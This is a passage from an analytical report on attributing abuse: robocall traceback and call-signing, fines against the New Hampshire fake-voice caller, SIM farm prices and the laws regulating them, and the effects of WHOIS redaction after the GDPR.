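The group's averages are more useful, though they also come from an interested party. The Industry Traceback Group reported that the average trace took about four days in 2020, less than half as long as the year before. USTelecom's later *For Providers* page puts the average at about three days per trace and less than 12 hours per hop. In a 2018 letter to USTelecom, the FCC wrote that the time needed for a traceback had fallen "from months to weeks" in two years, and that early attempts might have required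 ten or more subpoenas.

These figures agree, and the mechanism behind them is clear, so a large saving is very likely. Its exact size is less certain because the calls being traced have changed. TransNexus' *Industry Traceback Group analyzes robocall tracebacks* points out that longer paths take longer to trace, so the average tracing time falls if scammers happen to choose shorter routes. A fair comparison would use paths of equal length. Even so, traceback comes closer than anything in email to lowering the attribution cost itself, since investigators now complete the same task, finding the company that put a call on the network, in days.

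That company is often not the culprit, and the averages cover only the tracing needed to identify it. In the New Hampshire case, investigators still needed Life's records to trace the calls from Lingo to Kramer.

### What a signature on a call proves

The TRACED Act also led to a system of signed calls known as STIR/SHAKEN, a strained acronym for two technical standards. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature to it, using a certificate from an approved authority. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. If it is valid, the recipient's company knows which certificate holder signed the call and how much the signer was prepared to vouch for. There are three levels, called attestations:

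| Level | What the signing company asserts | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number shown | Whether the company checked properly, and who gave the customer its orders |
| B, partial | It knows the customer, but can't confirm the right to the number | Whose number it is |
| C, gateway | The call entered its network from a known point, often another company's network | The caller and the right to the number |

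The signature proves who made the assertion, not that it is true. Lingo gave the New Hampshire calls an A, although the number belonged to a household that had nothing to do with them. A phone company receiving those calls would have had more reason to trust them than if Lingo had not signed them. But the signature did correctly identify Lingo, and an investigator who knows the originating provider from the start can skip the hops in between.

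This shortcut works only sometimes. The Industry Traceback Group's letter to the FCC, *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2025), reports that tracebacks in 2024 identified a signing company in 70% of cases. Some calls arrive unsigned, partly because older telephone equipment cannot carry a signature. The signer was the originating provider in only 55%. In 336 traces of calls with an A, a company other than the originating provider had signed. Nine companies had given an A to calls but did not appear anywhere on the path the group traced.

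An A-level attestation from a company in the middle of the call's path is worth little, because that company has no direct relationship with the caller. Some of the mismatches arose because smaller phone companies paid others to sign calls for them. In November 2024 the FCC adopted a rule that still lets a company hire someone to do the technical work, but requires it to decide the attestation level itself and sign with its own certificate.

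TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises the traceback group's briefing to the FCC. TransNexus sells software that analyses call signatures, so it has an interest in the subject. The originating provider had signed the call in 65% of traces. In about 1,000 traces, a company further along the path had given the call an A or B attestation, and about 75 involved a spoofed number with an A. A few companies were signing with revoked certificates. The figures for the two years measure slightly different things, so the rise from 55% to 65% may not be a real improvement.

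These percentages all come from calls that somebody already suspected, so they don't measure how often the signatures on ordinary calls are wrong. They do show that criminals can get a good signature when they want one.

### A register of phone companies

The FCC maintains a public register called the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every company that carries voice calls must file an entry certifying how far it has adopted call signing and describing what it does to keep illegal robocalls off its network. Other phone companies may not take calls directly from a company without an entry, so removing a company from the database cuts it off from the American network.

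The database lists phone companies but not their customers. An investigator who looked up Lingo would have found a company to contact, but nothing about Life or Kramer. The traceback group still uses the database's contact details when it has never dealt with a company before, according to the USTelecom page for phone companies. The threat of removal from the database also gives companies a reason to answer.

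The entries in the register are of poor quality. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct deficient filings or explain why the FCC should not remove them. Later that month it adopted stricter rules, with larger fines for false information, an annual renewal, a filing fee and a more secure login. The problems continued in 2025, when the traceback group found entries that used the stolen identities of real companies. Such an entry is worse than a missing one, because an investigator who relies on it will go to an innocent business, and the companies that connect the impostor's calls will think it is respectable.

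State attorneys general have used the register to pressure small phone companies. In August 2025 their joint task force sent warning letters to 37 of them. State AG Report's *AGs call out major providers in ongoing robocall crackdown* reports the task force's claims that 13 companies had left the database, 19 no longer appeared in tracebacks, and at least four had dropped high-risk customers. The task force then told four much larger companies, Lumen, Peerless, Bandwidth and Inteliquent, in writing to stop routing millions of suspected illegal calls. All four were on the traceback group's list of supporters in 2021, so the companies that help pay for tracing may also earn money from carrying the calls.

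A company that stops appearing in tracebacks may have reformed, or its owners may have reopened under another name. The task force's results do not distinguish between these possibilities, so although they are good evidence of disruption, they are only weak evidence that anyone found the callers.

### Where the trail ends

The traceback group's letter gives the fullest recent figures. In this table, a "silent" company is one that left at least three requests unanswered during the year, so companies that ignored only one or two are not counted.

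| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops per robocall trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Phone companies identified | 699 | 714 |
| Companies seen for the first time | 270 | 275 |
| Silent companies | 94 | 77 |
| Subpoenas and similar demands received | 198 | 330 |
| Completed traces after which the caller was warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |

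Several of these changes are encouraging. The group ran about 15% more traces, paths were shorter and fewer companies failed to respond. Subpoenas rose by two thirds, which probably means investigators used the group more, since each subpoena can cover traces that used to need a separate subpoena at every hop. The robocall traces alone averaged 4.9 hops each and involved more than 17,000 separate questions to phone companies.

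The last row is less encouraging, as it shows that originating providers were less likely to act against the caller in 2024. A warning also does not identify anyone to the police. The group traces only a sample of calls, and the Free State Foundation quotes an estimate that Americans received 4.6 billion robocalls in February 2021 alone. One trace can represent a campaign of millions of calls, so the sample covers more calls than the number of traces suggests, but USTelecom warns agencies that it cannot run every trace they request.

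Criminals have also adapted to traceback. Some set up phone companies that impersonate real ones, even using similar domain names, so that other companies will agree to connect their calls. More companies now say they cannot find the call in their records, which ends the trace. The group then holds the last cooperative company responsible for accepting the traffic. This gives every company a reason to check its business partners, but it does not identify the caller. The group also traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes, devices that place calls through many mobile SIM cards.

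In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the originating provider reported that someone had broken into a customer's account or system and made the calls from there. When that happens, the trace leads to another victim. But the group's figure counts claims rather than proven break-ins, and a provider that wants to keep a profitable customer has a reason to make such a claim. About 45 traces in 2025 involved spoofed calls that came from a hacked calling platform and carried an A-level signature.

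New phone companies appear faster than regulators can act against them. Traces turned up about 23 unfamiliar companies a month in 2024 and 30 or more a month in 2025, so the task force's 37 letters would cover little more than one month's new companies. Carrying calls over the internet takes little equipment. The FCC describes firms with minimal staff, rented servers, online sign-ups and virtual offices, which compete on thin margins for customers who make huge numbers of short calls. Such a firm may disappear before anyone asks for its records.

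The share of traces that ended abroad fell from about half in 2020 to less than 10% in 2025. Investigators would face far fewer borders if scammers had really moved to the United States, but the group takes the country from what phone companies report about themselves, including their entries in the database, and most of the new companies gave American locations. A scammer overseas can register a company at a virtual office in an American city. Some of the decline may be real, since the FCC has made it harder to bring calls in from abroad, but nobody can tell how much from self-reported addresses.

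Foreign companies can also refuse to help. Commsrisk, a news site about risks in the telephone business, reports that Deutsche Telekom declined 90 American traceback requests, more than any other major operator. The FCC's 24-hour rule applies to domestic companies.

### Critics of the system and the FCC's answer

Some critics want the traceback group to publish more. ZipDX, a conferencing company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC in 2022 that the group should name companies that break the traceback or database rules, and should release this information at least monthly. An annual list does little against companies that may last only a few months. Faster publication would let honest phone companies refuse such customers sooner, but it would also warn the people under investigation.

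Commsrisk questions whether the American controls explain the fall in complaints. Complaints to the FCC about misleading caller ID fell 46%, from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024. Complaints about unsolicited faxes and about prerecorded or automatically dialled calls, which the FCC counts together, fell by only 14%. Britain has followed a different strategy, yet Commsrisk finds that complaints there have followed a remarkably similar trend. This weakens any argument that falling complaints show signing or traceback worked, though it does not prove the American measures useless.

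Phone companies worry about the cost of further rules. In *Comments Combatting Illegal Robocalls Through FCC Numbering Policies* (2026), INCOMPAS, a trade group for smaller network companies, supports closing gaps in the rules that it says the FCC acknowledges, but wants new duties only where the benefits clearly outweigh the costs. The proposed rules would require companies that hand out phone numbers to know more about their customers, which would shift part of the cost of identifying callers onto those companies.

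The FCC has responded by adding controls. In a 2026 statement, it described a new campaign against illegal robocalls "at every point in the call path", with a focus on prevention. In 2022, it sent letters to 13 internet phone companies about particular robocall campaigns, and those campaigns then stopped or shrank considerably. Bercu (2025), the executive director of the traceback group, told a congressional hearing that the power to remove companies from the database "gives real teeth to the regime".

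Bercu's argument is convincing when applied to phone companies. The FCC can put one out of business by stopping it from connecting calls, and it doesn't need to catch anybody to do so. But most of the FCC's evidence is about preventing calls rather than identifying callers.

### Fines without payment

In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Kramer $6 million, and it made the fine final in September. It set $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the offence was serious. The legal basis was the false caller ID, so using a human impressionist could have led to the same fine. Kramer confirmed receiving the proposal but offered no defence. When he did not pay, the FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department on 3 December 2024.

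The referral placed him on a list of ten such cases, the oldest from August 2018. Another concerns John Spiller and his associates, whom the FCC held responsible for about a billion spoofed calls. The FCC proposed a record $225 million fine in June 2020 and referred the case to the Justice Department in June 2023. The FCC can impose fines, but it depends on the department to sue for the money.

In 2024 neither body collected anything for violations of the section of the law that covers robocalls and spoofing. The Kramer fine was the only one the FCC imposed under that section that year, while the traceback group completed or attempted more than 5,000 traces. Many calls in a campaign lead to the same few people, so there are far fewer than 5,000 possible defendants, and other agencies also bring cases. Even so, sanctions are now more obviously in short supply than traces.

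New Hampshire's criminal case against Kramer also failed when a jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate. He had admitted ordering the calls, so more evidence about who made them would not have changed the result. The trial was about whether the calls were crimes. Kramer said he had wanted to show the need for rules on AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it.

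The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire, a civic group, and several voters brought a separate civil suit in federal court. The FCC's investigation drew on sworn statements that the magician and the former party chair had made for that suit. Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the parties agree on. Kramer did not defend the suit, and the court entered a default judgment of $22,500 against him, which he refused to pay.

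Investigators traced the call all the way to Kramer, and the FCC fined him about 40,000 times the price of the fake voice. But in the abuser's profit formula, only the amount collected counts as the sanction. If the fine goes unpaid, the deterrent is mostly the trouble and publicity Kramer faced, which might discourage a consultant with a reputation to protect but would mean little to an anonymous scammer abroad.

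In August 2024, Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million, far more than the court ordered Kramer to pay. The FCC had proposed a $2 million fine for the false signatures. Lingo also promised to follow strict signing rules and to do more thorough checks on its customers and the companies that send it calls. The FCC's total of zero for 2024 excludes this settlement because Lingo had broken the signing rules rather than the law on spoofing. Lingo had no part in writing the message or choosing the voters, but its business depended on the telephone network.

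## The price of fake accounts and the registration of SIM cards

A language model can write posts and replies for a thousand fake accounts, but somebody still has to open the accounts. Most online platforms text a one-time code to a new user's phone number and require the user to enter it to sign up. This ties each account to a phone number, and usually to a SIM card, the chip or built-in software that connects a phone to its network.

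SIM farms, which are banks of devices holding hundreds or thousands of SIM cards, sell a way round this check. A customer picks a platform and a country on a vendor's website and receives a phone number to enter on the platform. The code arrives at the farm, and the vendor's software passes it to the customer. The vendor can then sell the same number for use on another platform. In University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researcher Anton Dek says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram and make their profit on the rest.

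### A price index for fake accounts

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*. The index tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team identified seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. The index uses four vendors at a time and keeps others in reserve. The Jerusalem Post names the four used in the study as SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA. The published prices run from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

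According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the averages give more weight to vendors that offer more verifications. The averages therefore reflect what vendors advertise, which may differ from what customers buy. The team also suspected several vendors of reselling other vendors' numbers, so the advertised stock may count some numbers twice.

| | Average price | 1,000 accounts | Accounts for $1,000 |
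|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | 203 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | 309 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | 3,846 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | 10,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | 12,500 |

Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average price was 8 cents for the shopping platform Shopify, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon. Prices were much higher for the messaging apps, at $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram.

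The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded only 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which companies sell in bulk to businesses. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them, whereas a SIM card from an ordinary mobile company looks like any other customer's. If buyers also have to pay for failed attempts, 1,000 working accounts at the American average price cost about $1,240 from the first vendor and less than $290 from the second.

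The table leaves out several other costs. Many sign-up pages use puzzles to block automated programs, but *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that services with human workers solve them for $1 to $4 per thousand. The operator also needs internet connections that the platform has not blocked, and must replace any accounts it deletes. Replacement may matter most, because an account that lasts a day costs far more per post than one that lasts a year. Instead of signing up, an operator can buy ready-made accounts on an open market, which DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes as still growing.

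For a large operator, however, the table may overstate the cost. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older prices for Google accounts: 14 cents for a single code and up to 42 cents for a SIM card. A 42-cent card cost three times as much as a code if it was used to open one account, but only 8.4 cents per account if it was used to open five. Anyone running thousands of accounts therefore has good reason to own the cards, and the price of a single code is a poor measure of that operator's costs.

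The index also gives some evidence about who is buying accounts. The researchers examined prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the difference to the fact that the two messaging apps show a user's phone number. A foreign number would look odd to voters, while a Facebook account registered in one country can post about an election in another without most readers noticing. This explanation fits the pattern well, but it's impossible to tell from prices whether the buyers were foreign governments, local campaigners or scammers taking advantage of the election. The rise would also deter hardly any buyers, since 15% adds only about $150 to the price of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts.

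### Do identity rules make accounts expensive?

The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. A comparison between countries can't easily separate the two effects. EU DisinfoLab mentions a "striking link" between the cost of manipulation and the price of SIM cards in its notice for a talk by Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study. Expensive cards would make verifications expensive even without identity rules. Identity rules could also raise prices, because a farm would have to buy stolen documents or pay people to register cards in their own names.

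Russia fits the identity explanation poorly, because it requires identification from people who buy SIM cards, yet its verifications were the cheapest of the five countries. Such a rule may add almost nothing to the price if shops ignore it or sellers can satisfy it with somebody else's papers.

The cost of SIM cards can explain the British price without any reference to identity. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Vaux of Harrowden, who had served on a committee on digital fraud, described finding 1,000 pay-as-you-go cards on eBay for £999. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records his complaint that checks on bulk buyers were "laughably weak". At that price, a card costs a farm about $1.30, which it recovers by selling 13 verifications at the British average of 10 cents. That average is workable because the farm can sell verifications for hundreds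 of platforms.

### Before and after the bans

Prices from a single country before and after a change in the law would be better evidence, and Russia comes closest to providing them. A 2025 law banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. The study period ended before this, so the 8-cent average describes the market before the ban. The law disrupted the supply of Russian numbers, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A customer who needed only a cheap Facebook account could switch to a British number for about two cents more. The ban would matter much more to someone who needed a Russian number on Telegram.

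Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a good reason. The Act defines a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards for calls or messages. Broadcasting, public transport and freight tracking count as good reasons. Offenders face a fine, which is unlimited in England and Wales. A lawful supplier must record the buyer's name and address and how it checked the buyer's reasons. These records might help an investigator who finds a SIM farm identify its buyer, although criminal suppliers are unlikely to keep them.

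The ban took effect around the start of November 2026, too recently for a fair test of its effect on prices. Phone companies blocked more than a billion scam calls and messages over the past year, according to Home Office (2026) figures from 25 November, but most of this blocking came before the ban. The law also covers only removable SIM cards unless ministers extend it. Lord Vaux proposed an amendment to include eSIMs, which are built into the phone. The minister argued that eSIMs are easier to trace. Lord Vaux replied that this was not so in many countries and that an eSIM can come from anywhere, but he withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to keep the matter under review.

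Police have also targeted the farms directly. On 10 October 2025, they seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active SIM cards in an operation called SIMCARTEL, which took place mostly in Latvia. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and more than 3,000 victims. ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims* puts the number of fake accounts opened through the service at almost 50 million. That is almost 1,250 accounts for every card seized, though the network had presumably used and discarded many other cards.

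Through the raid, investigators identified people who allegedly ran the service, which is further than most investigations in this field get. According to The Record, the service's customers were criminals who rented the numbers to open accounts that they used in their own crimes. The five seized servers may hold records of these customers, but each customer would still need a separate investigation, possibly in another country.

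Vendors also seem easy to replace. A software developer's blog post, *SMS-Activate Shut Down*, reports that one of the index's four vendors closed in December 2025 and that the developer then tested five alternatives. This is weak evidence about the whole market, but it suggests that customers can still find a supplier when even a leading vendor closes.

### A name on the register

Compulsory SIM registration, unlike the bans, is meant to let police look up the phone number behind a fake account and get a name. Whether this lowers the cost of attribution depends on how often the name belongs to the person using the account.

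The registered holder of a number in a SIM farm is rarely the person who used it for abuse. ITPro describes the numbers in the SIMCARTEL case as "registered to people from more than 80 countries", which would mean that the registers pointed to tens of thousands of people other than the scammers. (CyberScoop interprets the same announcement as saying that the customers came from more than 80 countries.) In an older case, Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws* describes a vendor that relied on other people's infected phones. The registered holder of such a number may have shown a genuine passport and not know that anyone else is using the phone. As with the false entries in the American register of phone companies, the register then fails to identify the offender, although here the entry can be accurate.

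Suppose, for illustration, that a lookup costs $10 and checking whether the named person was responsible costs another $500. If the registered name is the offender's in 80% of cases, each correct identification costs about $640. At 5%, it costs $10,200, and the police question 19 innocent people for every offender. Registration could therefore make attribution much cheaper when a man threatens his former wife from his own phone. Its main effect on someone who rents numbers by the thousand would be to raise the launch cost, by making cards harder for the farm to get, and it would do very little to identify them.

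British police recently found SIM farm suspects without using a register of SIM holders. VodafoneThree, a mobile company, identified suspected SIM farm activity on its network and told the National Crime Agency and the City of London Police. A police unit funded by the banks then investigated. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reproduces the company's announcement of eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. The phone company and the banks bore part of the cost, but the announcement doesn't give the cost or the time taken, so it can't establish that this method is cheaper than using a register. Network data is still a promising way to find SIM farms, because a farm behaves differently from an ordinary phone even when its cards are registered in honest people's names.

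### The case against compulsory registration

Some people have no identity document with which to register a SIM card. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) examines this problem in Kenya and Tanzania, which both require registration. One participant had lost an identity card and couldn't use a photocopy to get a SIM card. People in this position may borrow or buy a card registered in someone else's name, and six participants thought the registration rules could push people to do this. The user then depends on the legal owner for their phone number, and the owner may have to answer for the user's calls. These arrangements also make the register less useful to the police.

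Surveillance is a wider objection, because a register covers everybody, and hardly anyone on it is a suspect. Phone companies know roughly where each phone is, so a government with a name for every number could find out whose phones were near a demonstration. A leak would expose the whole population and give criminals identities to use when registering more SIM cards.

Dissidents and journalists' sources can go to prison if they are identified. The companies that sell verifications claim to offer privacy, and some of their customers may want it. Russia's 2025 law made it harder to run fake accounts with Russian numbers, but it presumably also made it harder for a critic of the government to open an account that couldn't be traced to a passport. Professional scammers can afford to rent an identity, but someone hiding from the police has less money and more to fear if the person who rented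 it out talks.

Supporters of registration can reply that a prepaid phone already offers limited anonymity, because its movements and contacts often reveal its owner. A register that the police could search only with a court order would then add little to the state's powers, but would save investigators time. Victims also have interests, and around three million people in England and Wales lost money to fraud in the year to March 2025, according to VodafoneThree's announcement. Participants in Kenya and Tanzania overwhelmingly supported registration, including those who used cards in other people's names. The Cambridge researchers also want SIM cards to be harder to buy and register, as long as this does not unduly sacrifice privacy, according to *Verifying fake accounts via SMS cheaper* (2025), a reprinted Malaysiakini article.

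The reply is persuasive where courts are independent and almost everyone has identity documents. It is weakest where dissidents are in most danger, because the government may control the court that serves as the safeguard. SIM farms are also a poor reason to introduce a register, because professional operators are the people least likely to appear on it.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has put duties on phone companies instead. In October 2026 it fined the telecoms provider Tismi £437,500 for failing to prevent scammers from misusing its numbers (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*). In July it had ordered mobile networks to limit how many messages can be sent from pay-as-you-go SIM cards (Mobile News, *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*). Such a limit works without registering buyers' names, and it raises the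 launch cost of a text scam because the sender needs more cards. It should do less against fake accounts, because a farm that sells verifications mostly receives messages.

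## Domain ownership records before and after European privacy law

Only the authorities can normally search a SIM register, but until 2018 anyone could search the ownership records of most internet domains. A lookup service called WHOIS usually returned the name, postal address, email address and phone number of whoever had registered a domain such as example.com. European privacy law then led most of the companies that kept these records to hide the personal details. If open registers help with attribution, closing one should make attribution harder.

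People buy domains from a registrar, such as GoDaddy, which asks for their contact details. A registry manages all the domains with a particular ending, such as .org. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, used its contracts with registrars and registries to require free lookups of buyers' details for generic endings such as .com. It has no such contracts with the operators of national endings such as .uk.

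### How one record led to other domains

Criminals often buy hundreds or thousands of domains at once, so that they can switch to a new one when somebody blocks the one they are using. *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021) describes how investigators found these related domains. They looked up a domain from a phishing email, noted the registrant's email address or phone number, and searched a large collection of WHOIS records for the same details. Any matching domains went on a watchlist, and those with other signs of abuse went on a blocklist that mail filters could use.

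Criminals could easily lie to the registrar, so the name in the record was often false, but even a false name could link domains to each other. If a phisher registered 300 domains under the invented name "Anna Berg", an investigator who found one could search for the name, find the other 299, and treat them all as one case. A careless entry among the 300 might also contain a real address. The researcher who traced "cpyy" to a Chinese army unit relied on a registration record of this kind.

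Linking domains through their ownership records works only if the criminal reuses the same details. Weissinger and colleagues list rotating fake information as one reason the data became less useful, even to people with full access. Software can invent 300 different people almost as easily as one, so an open register would probably catch fewer careful criminals today than in 2018.

### What disappeared in May 2018

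The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. Eight days earlier, ICANN had issued a Temporary Specification that required companies to replace personal details in European records with a phrase such as "redacted for privacy" unless the registrant agreed to publication. Registrars still had to collect the details, but an investigator now had to ask each registrar for them.

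Lu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, measured the change using 1.2 billion records of 267 million domains, collected in 2018 and 2019. Their software detected redaction by looking for the same few phrases repeated across records, since genuine records differ from one another. Among GoDaddy's European customers, the share of records that still appeared to show personal details fell from 89% in early April 2018 to 0.2% in early August. Over 85% of 143 large registrars and registries hid European registrants' details on a large scale.

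More than 60% of large WHOIS providers also redacted non-European records, although the GDPR did not require it. Some registrars told Lu and colleagues that the instructions were vague and had come only a week before the deadline, so hiding everything seemed safest. The GDPR protects the data of private individuals, not companies. Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) estimates that registrars and registries had redacted the contact data for 57.3% of all domains, while perhaps 11.5% belonged to individuals the GDPR protects.

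Some registrants were hidden long before the GDPR. Proxy services, which list their own details in place of the customer's, covered 20.1% of domains in 2013 and about 29.2% in 2020. Interisle added these to the redacted domains and concluded that 86.5% of registrants could no longer be identified through WHOIS, a figure only partly due to the privacy law.

The public register also harmed some of the people listed in it. Lu and colleagues note that people bought proxy services to keep their details from spammers, marketing firms and fraudsters. The objection that SIM registration exposes dissidents applies even more strongly to a register that anyone can read. Marby (2021), then ICANN's chief executive, defended the new arrangement as a way to comply with the GDPR while preserving as much of WHOIS as possible.

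### What investigators said about their work

Two industry groups, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, surveyed WHOIS users a few months after the change and again in 2021. In M3AAWG (2018), the second group's announcement of the first survey, one respondent explains that investigators could no longer search for a registrant's other domains: "That devastates our ability to find all of the fraudulent domains". APWG and M3AAWG's *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (2018) provides the baseline for this comparison:

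| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Say their ability to attribute abuse is impaired | 73% | 89% |
| Did not know they could ask for hidden data | 49% | 13% |
| Requests answered within 24 hours | 11% | 6% |
| Requests that took more than a week | 36% | 61% |

The 2021 survey had 277 respondents, from mailing lists that reached an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people. About 40% were security professionals, 25% worked in law or intellectual property, and only 4% were in law enforcement. Many respondents had lost a free source of data that their employers used to sell protection or enforce trademarks, and people with a grievance were more likely to reply. Piscitello also worked for Interisle, so the survey and the 86.5% estimate are not fully independent. The two surveys had different samples, so the rise from 73% to 89% is weak evidence that things got worse.

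The differences between kinds of work are more convincing, because a general grievance among respondents would not explain them. Most respondents had found other ways to block malicious domains. Neither blocking a domain nor getting a court order to seize it requires the owner's name. Technical records, such as the time of registration and the servers a domain uses, remain public, and domains bought in bulk often have nearly identical time stamps. But nearly three quarters of respondents had found no alternative source of data for attribution.

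It is harder to say whether redaction led to more abuse. Over a third of respondents could not judge the number of malicious domains. Among those who could, 76% had seen an increase and 21% had seen no change. Weissinger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether redaction caused the increase or abuse was growing anyway. The responses are also impressions, which are less reliable than counts of abusive domains before and after May 2018.

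Even good counts of abuse would be an unreliable measure of how hard attribution is, because abuse could stay level while each investigation took longer. Criminals could already lie in ownership records or use a proxy before 2018, so redaction may have given them little extra protection while adding a great deal of time to investigations.

### Asking for a hidden record

ICANN launched the Registration Data Request Service in November 2023 as a two-year trial that registrars could choose whether to join. A police officer, security researcher or trademark owner fills in a form explaining why they need a registrant's details, and the service forwards it to the registrar. The registrar decides whether to release the data, usually by weighing the reason against the registrant's privacy.

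ICANN (2026) counted more than 3,700 requests over the two years. Registrars approved 26% and refused 55%. The remaining 19% were partly approved or concerned data that was already public. Law enforcement made only 16% of requests, half as many as intellectual property owners. At its peak, in February 2025, the service covered registrars with 60% of generic domains, but several large registrars left and the share had dropped to 46% by the end.

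Some of the heaviest users in the 2018 survey had each looked up more than 10,000 WHOIS records a day, which is more than the number of requests the new service received in two years. The service also can't replace the search for "Anna Berg", which turned up domains that nobody had suspected yet, because each request concerns a domain the investigator already suspects.

Up to June 2025, requests took an average of 7.7 days to approve and 16.4 days to refuse, according to the *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (GNSO, 2025), by a committee of the body that makes ICANN's policy on generic domains. A few very slow cases raise the averages, since half of the approvals up to July 2024 took two days or less, according to *RDRS may not be dead* (Murphy, 2025), a collection of reports from a domain industry news site. Investigators in the 2021 survey said they needed answers about phishing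 and malicious software in less than three days, because a campaign does most of its damage in its first hours or days.

Many refusals had little to do with privacy. Registrars cited the law 651 times, and 639 times they said that the request was incomplete or that the requester had not answered questions. The service does not verify who is asking, and the committee found that some people had wrongly filed their requests as coming from law enforcement. Registrars therefore have to check an investigator's identity before helping to identify a suspect, and a mistake may give a stranger someone's home address.

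By June 2025, the service had cost ICANN $2.87 million, and registrars had fully approved 837 requests. That is about $3,430 per approval, or $1,460 without the cost of building the service. Murphy did a similar calculation for the first year and got $3,181. One more request costs ICANN almost nothing, so the cost per approval would fall if more people used the service. But that cost excludes the requester's and registrar's time, and an approved requester gets only a registration record, which may be false.

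Tucows, one of the large registrars that left the service, says it makes registrars look less helpful than they are. Tucows' *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)* explains that customers who want help with their own domains sometimes use the service by mistake, and the registrar has to record their requests as denied. Tucows runs its own system, where it can pass such messages to the right team. According to Tucows' *Tiered Access update*, it disclosed data in 60% of the 116 requests it received in the last four months of 2025 and denied 6%. The company attributes these results to better-prepared requests.

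These results show that a registrar can answer most serious requests, but Tucows has an interest in making its system look good, and it charges commercial users at least $3,000 a year. Other registrars have disclosed much less. Weissinger and colleagues cite the brand-protection company AppDetex, which sent more than 4,500 requests to 182 registrars over six months in 2020 and 2021 and received registrant data for only 10% of them.

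The service is still temporary. In March 2026, ICANN's board rejected the existing plan for a permanent system and asked for a new one, as its chair explained in a letter (Sinha, 2026). The board wants all registrars to take part, a way to request the details behind proxies run by registrars' affiliates, deadlines for urgent requests, and a way to check that police requests are genuine. The present service will run until November 2027. Governments hope the team drafting the new plan will finish by early 2027, according to ICANN's *GAC Communique Drafting (4 of 5)* (2026).

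Another proposal, which an ICANN working group is drafting, would restore part of the old search by requiring registrars to check a customer's other domains after finding that one is abusive. Tucows' *ICANN86 Policy Recap* supports the idea but calls the draft overbroad in some ways. Registrars could link the domains without publishing anything, and they would pay for the checks. But each registrar can see only its own customers' details, so a criminal who spread 300 domains across ten registrars would still be hard to follow.

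### Verifying registrants

Faster access to ownership records helps little if the details in them are false. ICANN's rules give a registrar 15 days to verify a new customer's contact information, and the customer can use the domain in the meantime. GAC's *Registration Data Issues*, a June 2026 briefing for the committee of governments that advises ICANN, records the governments' request that registrars verify the information before the domain can be used. Tucows, a registrar, responds that, based on its own data, this would reduce abuse only slightly. It wants an independent study of the whole industry before the rules change.

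Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete registration data and to publish how they verify it. They must publish data that is not personal, which should make many company records public again. They must also answer justified requests for personal data within 72 hours, though the answer may be a refusal.

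The directive's preamble says companies should verify at least one way of contacting the registrant, such as an email address or a phone number. This check confirms that someone can receive a message there, but not who that person is, so a phisher could pass it with a phone number rented from a SIM farm for ten cents.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had to pass by 17 October 2024. Most missed the deadline, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had still not reported full adoption. Registrars have therefore faced different rules, starting at different times, depending on the country.

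### Two company registers that moved in opposite directions

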